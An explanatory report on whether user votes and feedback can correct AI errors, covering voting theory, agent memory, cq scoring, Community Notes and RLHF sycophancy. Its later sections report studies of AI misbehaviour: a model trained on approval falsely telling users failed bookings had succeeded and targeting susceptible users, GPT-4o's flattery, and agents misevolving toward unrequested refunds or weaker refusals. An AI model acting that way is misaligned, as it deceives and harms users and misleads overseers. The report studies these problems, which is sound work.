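
Majority voting is partly the cause of this. With 101 independent votes, a wrong answer would get about 56 percent approval and a right one about 90 percent, so software that used a 76 percent threshold would nearly always tell them apart. The votes contain enough information to find the error, but majority voting ignores the size of the majority.

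Independence is harder to achieve, because votes can be statistically dependent even when no voter influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. Voters share evidence, training and working conditions, and these can mislead them all at once. Suppose €1,200 was last year's limit and every caseworker learned it from the same handbook. Nearly all of them would approve it even if they voted in secret and never discussed the answer, so a hundred of their votes would be little more evidence than the handbook alone.

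According to the encyclopedia entry, this leads to a dilemma. Independence is more plausible if we consider only cases with the same shared influences, such as cases in which the handbook is out of date. But when the handbook is out of date, most voters will be wrong, so the competence condition fails. The entry therefore rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and defends a weaker claim, that larger groups tend to be more reliable if their members are competent more often than not. The office can therefore expect votes to improve the store on the whole, but this gives it no reason to trust a heavily upvoted answer on a point that the staff handbook gets wrong.

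### Votes that follow other votes

Voters may also influence one another, particularly when they can see the current score. In the table above, the nine people who copied the first upvote added no evidence, so the ten votes together justified only 53 percent confidence. Partial copying also weakens the evidence. If b is 0.8 and each later voter is equally likely to copy the first upvote or judge independently, ten upvotes justify about 65 percent confidence, compared with 76 percent for independent votes.

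Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, measured how much one early vote affects later ones. Their five-month experiment ran on a social news site, where users post links and vote on one another's comments. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither, so any systematic difference in later votes had to come from the artificial vote and not from the quality of the comment.

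When researchers gave a comment an artificial upvote, the next person to see it was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than without the added vote. According to MIT News, these comments' final ratings were 25 percent higher on average, and the comments were 30 percent more likely to reach a very high rating.

Artificial downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but even more users responded with upvotes, which cancelled out their effect. Aral, one of the researchers, said that people are more sceptical of negative influence and more likely to correct it.

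In the benefits office, this asymmetry could help correct some mistakes but preserve others. If a caseworker mistakenly downvoted a correct answer, her colleagues might upvote it to compensate. But if somebody mistakenly upvoted the €1,200 limit, others could follow, and if a well-informed caseworker then downvoted it, her colleagues might offset her vote too.

The effect may be smaller in an office than on the news site. It appeared for comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Benefits rules might be more like IT than politics, because they are facts a reader can look up. Duncan Watts, who had researched social influence, also asked whether the site's users were just inclined to vote positively. Comments on news stories rarely have a correct answer, so Muchnik and colleagues' finding that early votes change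 later ones doesn't show that they make a group believe false things. Any such influence still matters for the odds rule, because votes that depend on one another carry less information than the same number of independent votes.

### How a high score leads to more use

A high score also changes which answers people see. Suppose the store contains two answers about the income limit, one with the wrong figure of €1,200 and one with the correct €1,400. Both start with a score of 0.5. The wrong one happens to get the first upvote, so its score rises to 0.67 and the software lists it first. Suppose also that 90 percent of caseworkers read only the top answer, and one in ten readers votes.

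Over the next 100 readings, the wrong answer gets about nine more votes. If b is 0.8, about seven of them are upvotes, which brings its score to 0.75. The correct answer gets one vote, and even if that is an upvote, its score rises only to 0.67, so the wrong answer stays on top. The correct answer should overtake it eventually, because voters approve it more often, but it collects votes so slowly that this could take several hundred readings, and most caseworkers read the wrong limit in the meantime.

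Hiding an answer has the opposite effect, because it freezes the answer's score. If two early downvotes are enough to hide the correct answer, it gets no further votes, so later voters can't correct the mistake.

Copies can spread the error beyond the answer that people vote on. A caseworker might paste the €1,200 figure into a case note, and the model might later read that note when it answers a question about couples or students. The new answer starts with its own score and no downvotes. A colleague who compares the two answers may take their agreement as confirmation, although both come from the same mistake. If votes later remove the original answer from the store, the copies remain.

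### AI agents that learn from their own outputs

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when AI agents reuse their own stored outputs. Given a new task, each of the three agents they tested searched its memory for the most similar past tasks and used its earlier outputs as examples to follow. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted the path a self-driving car should take, and one identified types of attack on networks of connected devices.

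The researchers compared four rules for what goes into an agent's memory. Under the first, the agent kept only a fixed set of starting examples. Under the second, it stored everything it produced. Under the third, a language model judged whether each output was good enough to keep. Under the fourth, the researchers kept only outputs that matched the known correct answer closely enough. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent succeeded.

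| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every output made two of the agents worse than adding nothing and made almost no difference to the third. When a new task resembled an old one, the agents closely imitated the old output, so a wrong output led to more wrong outputs, which were also stored. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To confirm it, they replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones and changed nothing else, and the agent improved straight away. When it stored everything, or whatever the language model approved, the gap between its normal results and those with corrected memory grew as it handled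 more tasks.

Careful selection reversed the trend, and the agents that stored only correct outputs kept improving. Filtering by the language model's approval nearly doubled the health-records agent's success rate compared with adding nothing, but it left the driving agent worse off, so a moderately good filter doesn't always help.

In another part of the study, the software deleted a stored output if the agent had used it several times and the tasks that relied on it had gone badly on average. This is closer to voting, where a store might drop an answer after enough bad reports. When the task results were judged against the correct answers, deletion raised the network agent's success rate from 63.3 to 67.7 percent and the health-records agent's from 38.9 to 42.7. When the language model judged them, the network agent's rate fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent and the driving agent's from 37.0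 to 34.0, while the health-records agent gained less than a point. The language model had misjudged some results, so the software deleted useful examples.

The paper calls the strict selection "human evaluation", but no people took part. The researchers simulated a human evaluator by checking outputs against the correct answers, so this evaluator was far more reliable than the people in the experiments on catching errors. The strict results show what feedback could achieve at its best. Caseworkers who catch 44 percent of errors might do no better than the language model did. Also, most tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, although the researchers found similar trends with other models.

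Deleting records that the agent rarely used had little effect on success. With the language model as judge, it cut the health-records agent's memory from 1,881 records to 379, while the success rate fell only from 31.4 to 30.3 percent. Such a rule saves space but doesn't target errors, so it would keep a wrong answer that the agent used often.

### Success that misleads

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a customer-service agent that remembers which of its past actions earned good ratings. Customers who got refunds rated the agent well, so it starts offering refunds to people who have not asked for one. The ratings accurately reflected customers' satisfaction, but they did not measure whether a refund was the right decision for the company.

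To test for this, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request for which the previously successful action would be wrong. In a medical case, the agent's memory suggested that patients responded well to reassurance and deep breathing, and the agent gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the previously successful action against the interests of the user or the organisation in more than 60 percent of cases. GPT-5 did so least often of the seven models.

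The researchers deliberately put a misleading pattern in the memories, so the 60 percent figure measures how readily agents follow such patterns, not how often the patterns arise. But one could easily arise in the benefits office. Caseworkers might upvote short, definite answers because they save time, and an agent that learned from those votes might start leaving out exceptions.

Shao and colleagues also found harm when nobody had planted a pattern. They had a coding agent work through a set of programming problems three times and store the strategies it drew from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 percent when it was given the stored strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The strategies were about solving programming problems, so someone who reviewed them one by one for accuracy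 might well have found nothing wrong. The result covers one agent and one model, but it suggests that people who vote on individual entries can miss the effects those entries have in combination.

*MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests agents whose memories mix correct and misleading information, gives a simpler example. A user tells a medical assistant that caffeine relieves headaches, and the assistant stores this as advice after the user reports a good result. Users may judge by how they feel at that moment, so even sincere confirmation can be a poor basis for advising other users.

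### The scoring rule in cq

In cq, Mozilla.ai's store of notes by coding agents, each note starts with a score of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, according to the documentation's *Schema* page. The score cannot go above 1 or below 0, so a new note reaches the maximum after five confirmations in a row.

One flag therefore cancels one and a half confirmations. Whether votes lower a wrong note's score depends on how often agents flag it. If agents flag it a share c of the time and confirm it otherwise, the score changes on average by 0.1 × (1 − c) − 0.15 × c per vote, which is positive whenever c is below 40 percent. If they flag it 20 percent of the time, the score rises on average by 0.05 per vote and reaches 1 after about ten votes. If they flag it 44 percent of the time, the score falls on average by 0.01 per vote.

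The upper limit also means that two notes with the same votes can have different scores, depending on the order of the votes. A note that gets 20 confirmations and then two flags ends at 0.7, but it ends at 1 if the flags come first. This may be deliberate, since recent flags could mean that a software update has made the note obsolete.

Agents can flag a note as stale, incorrect or a duplicate, and the page gives a single penalty for all three. A duplicate may be accurate, so its lower score would not help an agent decide whether to believe it. Agents can explain their flags, but the server never passes the explanations on to agents that later look up the note.

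cq's votes are arguably worth more than the caseworkers', because agents are supposed to confirm a note after it has proved correct in use, and code that fails to run is hard to overlook. Mozilla.ai's announcement *cq* puts the idea as "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." If agents confirmed 90 percent of right notes and only 20 percent of wrong ones, five independent confirmations would raise the probability that a note is right from 50 percent to more than 99.9 percent, and a score of 1 would be about right. With the caseworkers' assumed rates of 90 and 80 percent, five confirmations would raise it to only 64 percent. Mozilla.ai's documentation gives no measured rates for agents, so it is unclear which pair of rates is closer to theirs.

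Agents' confirmations aren't fully independent either, because many coding agents run on the same few models and are likely to make the same mistakes. According to the *Architecture* page, confirmations from three agents at three independent organisations should carry more weight than 800 from two organisations, and an agent that looks up a note can see which families of models confirmed it. But the scoring constants add 0.1 for every confirmation regardless of where it comes from, so an agent that read only the score couldn't tell which organisations or model families the confirmations came from.

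*Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft proposal for cq, adds a remedy for old notes. If no agent confirms a note for 90 days, its score begins to fall. This would help with an income limit that changes every year, unless agents kept confirming the old figure out of habit and so kept its score from falling.

The public version is still at an early stage. Mozilla.ai has opened a hosted service, announced in *cq exchange*, with a shared collection of notes called the Global Commons. According to the *Introduction* page, the company supplies the notes for now and plans to add notes nominated by the community. There is therefore little evidence yet of how votes from many unrelated organisations affect the scores.

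Wilson argues that cq's human review of shared notes "directly satisfies" Article 14 of the AI Act. That goes too far, because approving a note is different from supervising the agent that acts on it, and agents can raise the note's score afterwards without asking the reviewer. Wilson is more cautious about accuracy, saying reviewers provide "legitimacy" but do not verify the underlying observation. They can judge whether a note looks correct and safe to share, but they cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made the observation.

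## When has user feedback corrected AI errors?

User feedback has corrected AI outputs most when people explained what was wrong and a person or program then revised the output. Votes can lower the score of the incorrect €1,200 income limit, but they can't supply the right figure. The most favourable evidence comes from experiments on written criticism and from Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers rate short fact-checks, many of them now written by AI.

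### Written criticism

In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, written feedback nearly doubled the share of faulty answers that the smaller model repaired. The answers were to hard questions, such as programming and maths problems, and contained small errors. One error removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would have deleted every account. The researchers knew what each error was, so they could use another model to check whether each revision had fixed it. The results of these checks mostly matched the judgments of human annotators.

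The researchers also varied how detailed the feedback was. They tested the two vaguer kinds on fewer questions. The table shows the percentage of faulty answers each model repaired. The smaller model's success rates without feedback and with a full explanation are somewhat lower elsewhere in the paper.

| What the model received | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3 | 49.2 |
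| A statement that the answer was wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| A description of the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Even feedback that said only "this is wrong" helped, but in this experiment that feedback was always accurate. Real users also complain about correct answers, so a model that revised after every complaint might replace correct figures with wrong ones. An explanation gives whoever revises the answer something to check. For example, if a caseworker types "the limit is €1,400", a colleague can look up the limit.

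Don-Yehiya and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of criticism from real conversations. The larger model's revisions resolved the user's complaint in 70 percent of cases when the model had not seen the complaint and in 89 percent when it had. For the smaller model, the share rose from 26 to 53 percent.

These gains are large, but they are weaker evidence that feedback corrected errors. There was no known right answer, so the judge model checked whether the revision did what the user had asked, and a user can ask for the wrong thing. Agreement between its verdicts and a human's was also poor, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

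The experiment may also explain why earlier researchers, who had often asked a model which of two revisions was better overall, found such feedback unhelpful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made the same comparison for planted errors that the larger model had fixed only with feedback. The judge model chose the corrected answer just 54.6 percent of the time, and otherwise chose the answer that still contained the error or called a tie. It seemed to favour improvements in style, whereas feedback had led to more changes in content. An office that used an AI judge to test its feedback system could therefore conclude that good corrections had achieved nothing.

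### Dislike buttons

Researchers have tested simple feedback signals, such as buttons, on video platforms, where software chooses what each person sees. In these tests, an "error" is any recommendation the user doesn't want. Correcting these errors is an easier test for a button than correcting factual ones would be, because users don't need expertise to know what they dislike.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) set up automated TikTok accounts that watched videos on one topic until TikTok recommended many more of them. Some accounts then kept watching, some skipped every video on the topic, and some pressed "Not Interested" on each one. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16 percent for those that skipped them and 4.75 percent for those that pressed the button. That last share was statistically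 indistinguishable from the share for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

The button was less reliable across the full experiment, which covered cooking, fitness and sports betting in 15 runs. It worked better than skipping in ten runs and made no clear difference in the other five. The researchers then had some accounts stop pressing it and watch videos on the topic again. The topic returned in five of the 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped. The topic's return isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind.

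Kaplan told Northeastern Global News (2026) that people should use the button because it generally works better than swiping past a video. But the automated accounts pressed it every time, and few people would be that persistent, especially since TikTok puts the button in a menu.

An older experiment gave less encouraging results. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a 2022 test in which volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. For one group the button sent YouTube nothing, and for each of the others it sent a different signal. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos to see whether YouTube kept recommending videos similar to ones the volunteers had rejected.

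Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Dislike" prevented 12 percent of bad recommendations and "Not interested" prevented 11 percent, compared with the group whose button did nothing. Removing the video from the user's history prevented 29 percent, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent. Mozilla suggests that users may see the two more effective options as instructions and the other two as expressions of taste. A dislike doesn't show whether the person objects to the topic, the presenter or that one video. Mozilla could not see how YouTube processed the signals, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

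The extension also made feedback easier to give. After Mozilla excluded the heaviest users, people who saw the one-click button gave 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 for people who had only YouTube's own controls. A better button can therefore increase participation, but more clicks will not help much if each one has little effect. In December 2025, YouTube was testing a design for its short videos that merged "Dislike" with "Not Interested", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube hid the dislike button. Now it's considering a name change* (2025). Those two signals had worked least well in Mozilla's experiment.

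### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes also relies on simple ratings but combines them differently. A contributor writes a note that corrects a post or adds context, and others rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for Meta's platforms, where people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree on a note.

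The calculation has several steps, which *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) outlines:

1. The software gathers the ratings, leaving out notes with fewer than five and people who have rated fewer than ten.
2. It looks for patterns in who has rated notes alike, and places every rater and note on a scale of viewpoints.
3. It estimates how helpful each note is once it has allowed for those viewpoints.
4. It removes raters whose judgments have proved unhelpful, then repeats the calculation.
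5. It compares each note's helpfulness score with a threshold.

Nobody tells the software who is left-wing or right-wing. It finds the main division among raters by itself, as *Community Notes by X* explains. In simplified form, it looks for the numbers that best fit this equation across all ratings:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

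A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive, so the software predicts a high rating, and such a rating adds little to the note's helpfulness score. If they are on opposite sides, the term is negative, and a high rating suggests that the note is helpful to people who would normally reject it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), which tests the method in simulations, gives the thresholds for publication as a helpfulness score of at least 0.4 and a viewpoint within 0.5 of zero.

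Suppose 100 people, 80 on one side and 20 on the other, rate two notes. For simplicity, assume also that the raters are equally generous, the two sides have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average in the equation is 0.25.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | 90% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the other 20 | 10% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 74% | 70% |
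| Note's viewpoint | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A would rank first by vote count, but it fails the agreement rule because almost all its support comes from one side. Adding more raters from that side would not change this. X's actual software is more cautious because it repeats the calculation with extra, extreme ratings from invented raters and uses a low estimate of the note's helpfulness.

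The rule can also keep accurate notes from the public. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how contributors use professional fact-checks, reports the criticism that the method may neglect claims that are verifiably true or false but contentious. If one side refuses to accept a correct figure, the note containing it may never appear. Requiring agreement across viewpoints also doesn't help if both sides make the same mistake, such as relying on a figure from an outdated staff handbook.

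### Are the notes that pass accurate?

X does not check notes against a known answer, so researchers have to judge their accuracy separately. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at the company that runs X, cites a study that examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. This is the strongest evidence that the system can select accurate notes, but it covers only one subject, on which there was plenty of published research to cite.

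*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a less favourable result for health notes. Of the notes that people had rated helpful, its AI-based checks rejected 11.7 percent as irrelevant and 14 percent as incorrect. The researchers examined 89 notes that were relevant but apparently wrong. Some made claims that their sources did not support, some distorted a source, and others drew overly broad conclusions. The researchers conclude that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour.

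The 14 percent figure may be too high, because AI models can rate fact-checks harshly. In *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), four leading models scored notes from the Chinese social network Weibo lower than people did on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was particularly large for evidence and objectivity, where it reached 1.7 points. The two studies used different models and notes, so we can't use one to correct the other's figures. But because models and people can disagree this much, a note that fails an AI check does not prove that its raters were wrong.

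Fan and colleagues also compared the quality of notes with the number of likes, comments and reposts they received, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.068, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). In one example, a note backed by evidence got nine likes while an unsupported accusation attracted thousands of reactions. This is a good reason not to rank fact-checks by popularity. The finding is only indirect evidence about helpfulness ratings, because users who like a note aren't asked whether it is helpful, and Weibo's own staff review the notes.

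*Fact-check?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, covering 19,042 posts that people had asked Grok, the AI model built into X, to check. Among posts that a contributor had written a note against, X displayed a note on 27.5 percent of those Grok judged false and 15.5 percent of those it judged true. The share of "helpful" ratings differed much less, at 54.7 and 47.8 percent. The final decisions therefore separated the two groups better than the raw ratings did, but the agreement rule may not be the reason, since any strict threshold can turn a small difference in ratings into a larger one in outcomes.

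Grok can also be wrong, and a note on a true post can be appropriate. More than a third of the notes displayed on posts that Grok classified as true addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or side details without disputing the main claim. Ratings therefore appear to contain some information about truth, but a "helpful" rating covers more than whether a note is correct.

### AI-written notes and human ratings

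Since September 2025, outside programs have been able to propose notes on X, but people still decide through their ratings which notes the public sees. Raters are therefore judging AI outputs on a large scale. The most active program, Community Writer, comes from X's own team. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those that reached "helpful" status.

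The program's team trained one of its writing models on data about which notes people had found helpful. X also uses ratings of an AI writer's earlier notes to limit how many it may submit each day, from 50 at a success rate of 10 percent to 500 at 20 percent. The success rate is based on the number of notes raters approve minus the number they reject.

While volunteers rate a note, Community Writer checks their feedback every minute. X provides the ratings grouped by the raters' viewpoints, along with reasons such as "insufficient sourcing". If a model predicts that the note will not succeed, the program deletes it, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves the volunteers' time and removes many poor notes before the public sees them.

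But early deletion ends the rating process, so later raters can't save a correct note that was rated poorly at first. Miller and colleagues tested how well the program predicts a note's final status, not how often it deletes accurate notes. Their results show that human ratings can control a very productive AI writer, but it is unknown how many factual errors those ratings removed.

### Notes that people help to revise

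In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which a language model drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that a contributor's request for a note now also starts a draft. Other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. The model selects which suggestions to adopt, and the software determines whether to publish a new version. The ratings determine whether the public sees the result.

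*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of these notes up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The notes received 211,850 pieces of feedback. Only about 10,600, or 5 percent, were written suggestions, and nearly all the rest were ratings.

Users challenged a claim in about 40 percent of the suggestions, discussed X's policies or whether the post needed a note in 21 percent, and asked for more context in 16 percent. Less often, they criticised the sources, expressed a personal opinion, objected to AI-written notes or proposed wording changes. Almost half of the suggestions contained nothing another person could verify.

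The model adopted criticism of sources most often, at 37.7 percent, followed by wording changes at 31.3 percent. It adopted only 4 percent of objections to AI and 1.2 percent of personal opinions. These rates count full and partial adoption, as judged by another AI model. The model also adopted suggestions more often when they contained checkable details or clear instructions on what to change.

Both the final version and the best version of a note scored significantly higher for helpfulness than the first draft, although scores often fell along the way. Notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three. Among 285 revisions that had adopted at least one suggestion, scores rose by about 0.085 more when a suggestion had challenged a claim, a substantial difference given that a note needs about 0.4 for publication. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led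 to smaller gains.

These gains are promising, but they don't establish that the notes became more accurate, or that the suggestions caused all of the improvement. De and colleagues measured quality by the raters' helpfulness scores. Only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so different people often judged the two. The software also replaces low-scoring drafts more readily, and an unusually low first score will tend to rise at the next measurement even if the note is no better. A comparison with drafts that the model revised without seeing any suggestions would help separate these effects.

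Despite the improvements, only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 9 percent of notes by people and 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone. This may be due to low quality or a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI-only notes and 23 for human-written ones. According to Miller and colleagues, a note effectively needs ten ratings to reach "helpful" status, so at least half of the collaborative notes had little chance of reaching it, however good they were.

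Revision makes this shortage worse, because X treats each new version as a new note that needs its own ratings. De and colleagues propose carrying over some information from earlier ratings and notifying previous raters when a note changes. The raters were also more polarised than those who rated other notes, which makes agreement harder.

Posts with collaborative notes may also have differed from other posts. More than three-quarters of them had no other proposed note, perhaps because they were harder to check or interested fewer people. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that human suggestions make AI notes worse. Of the posts with a helpful collaborative note, 66 percent had no other helpful note, so some of them would otherwise have gone uncorrected.

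### Which conditions matter for a stored answer

One well-informed person may be enough to correct an error if others can check what she says. In the planted-error experiment, one accurate explanation was more useful than a complaint alone. Community Notes needs raters with different viewpoints because its subjects are often political, and no single judge would satisfy everyone. The income limit is simpler because the regulation specifies it. If a caseworker writes "the limit is €1,400" and links to the relevant paragraph, the office gains little by waiting for colleagues with different opinions to agree.

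Diverse raters would be more useful for questions that require judgment, such as whether an irregular payment from a relative counts as income. Caseworkers in one branch might approve any answer that matches their local habit. The office could require support from several branches before raising an answer's score, though this would not reveal a mistake that all the branches share.

The evidence about sources is mixed. De and colleagues found that the model adopted suggestions with verifiable details more often, but those details did not independently predict a larger rise in ratings. Raters may care more about what a note says than about how well its author supported it. A link is still useful to the benefits office because whoever revises the answer can use it to tell a real correction from a confident mistake.

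A person or a system also has to make the correction. If a specialist replaces the figure, the new answer should not keep the old one's upvotes, because the caseworkers who gave them approved €1,200. But if the score resets to zero, the software may rank the new answer below older ones that contain the same error. The specialist would need to find and correct those as well.

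## What happens when models are trained on user feedback?

A specialist in the benefits office can delete the stored answer that gives the income limit as €1,200. But if the software company has retrained the model on caseworkers' votes, she has nothing comparable to delete, because the votes have changed how the model answers in general. To undo that change, the company would have to retrain the model again or go back to an earlier version.

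### How votes become a reward

Developers often turn votes into training in four steps:

1. They collect answers together with users' votes on them.
2. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a user is to approve an answer.
3. The main model writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training software adjusts the main model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring answers and less likely to write low-scoring ones.

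The last two steps repeat many times. None of the four steps checks an answer against the regulations, so the model can learn a wrong figure if caseworkers approve it. Developers can add separate rewards for other qualities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer among the things the company considers. The relative weight of these rewards shapes what the model learns.

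Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often. Suppose a caseworker asks, "The limit is €1,200, isn't it?" and the model can either agree or correct her. In an idealised version of the training, the odds that it agrees change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing with the user minus the reward for correcting her, and β measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model agreed 20 percent of the time before training and the gap is 1, it will agree 40 percent of the time after training when β is 1 and 65 percent when β is 2. If correcting her earns 1 more than agreeing, the model will agree 8 percent of the time when β is 1 and 3 percent when β is 2.

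The reward gap between an agreeing answer and the alternative comes from the people who gave the feedback. Reward models often learn from people's choices between two answers, and under the usual formula, a gap of 1 means that people choose the agreeing answer about 73 percent of the time. Training then exaggerates this preference if β, the strength of optimization, is high enough.

Training does less damage if the model rarely agreed with the wrong figure beforehand. At a starting rate of 0.1 percent, the same gap would raise agreement to only 0.7 percent, even with β at 2. When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common, even if corrections score better on average.

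Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and rarer on the others.

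These reward models favoured the truth on most questions but encouraged the mistake on a large minority. User votes may encourage mistakes more than paid raters' judgments do, because a caseworker who votes on the reply to her own question may share the mistake in it, whereas an independent rater might not. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models learn more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, but they did not test this.

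### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. In its fuller account, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account includes a comparison with a version trained without the clicks, so it is unclear how much of the flattery they caused.

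OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good before its release, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

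The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which answers people prefer, and how much they use the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are sound.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its staff then monitored how people used the model and what feedback they gave, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

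Users' clicks had contributed to the problem by helping to train the model, and their feedback after the release helped OpenAI to recognise it. The company thanked "everyone who's spoken up". But only OpenAI's staff could withdraw the update, and the company had released it despite its own testers' doubts.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and might let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

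### An earlier experiment with simulated users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what a model might learn if approval were its only reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy-like support, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and politics.

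The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, for example, its booking tool failed. Users could not see this and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In the therapy-like conversations, the researchers also varied how many users would reward bad advice. In one version, 98 percent of users rewarded sound advice, and the other 2 percent rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage the 2 percent and give everyone else sound advice. It identified the 2 percent from character descriptions hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed the hints about gullibility.

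Such behaviour would be easy to miss. If 2 percent of conversations involve susceptible users, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of these. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model, and any difference disappeared when only 2 percent of users were susceptible.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety-training examples into the data, up to 75 percent of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and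 instead tried, more subtly, to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The experiment shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers. They acknowledge that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic, because users who took the model's harmful advice had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Llama-3-8B is also small by current standards, though the researchers saw similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

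Later evidence from real users supports part of the warning. Models trained on user approval have become more flattering and have learned tricks that earn good ratings. The more alarming finding, that a model can single out susceptible people, has less support. OpenAI does not address it in its accounts of GPT-4o, and Meta did not test for it in the largest published trial of training on user reactions.

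### Meta's training on heart reactions

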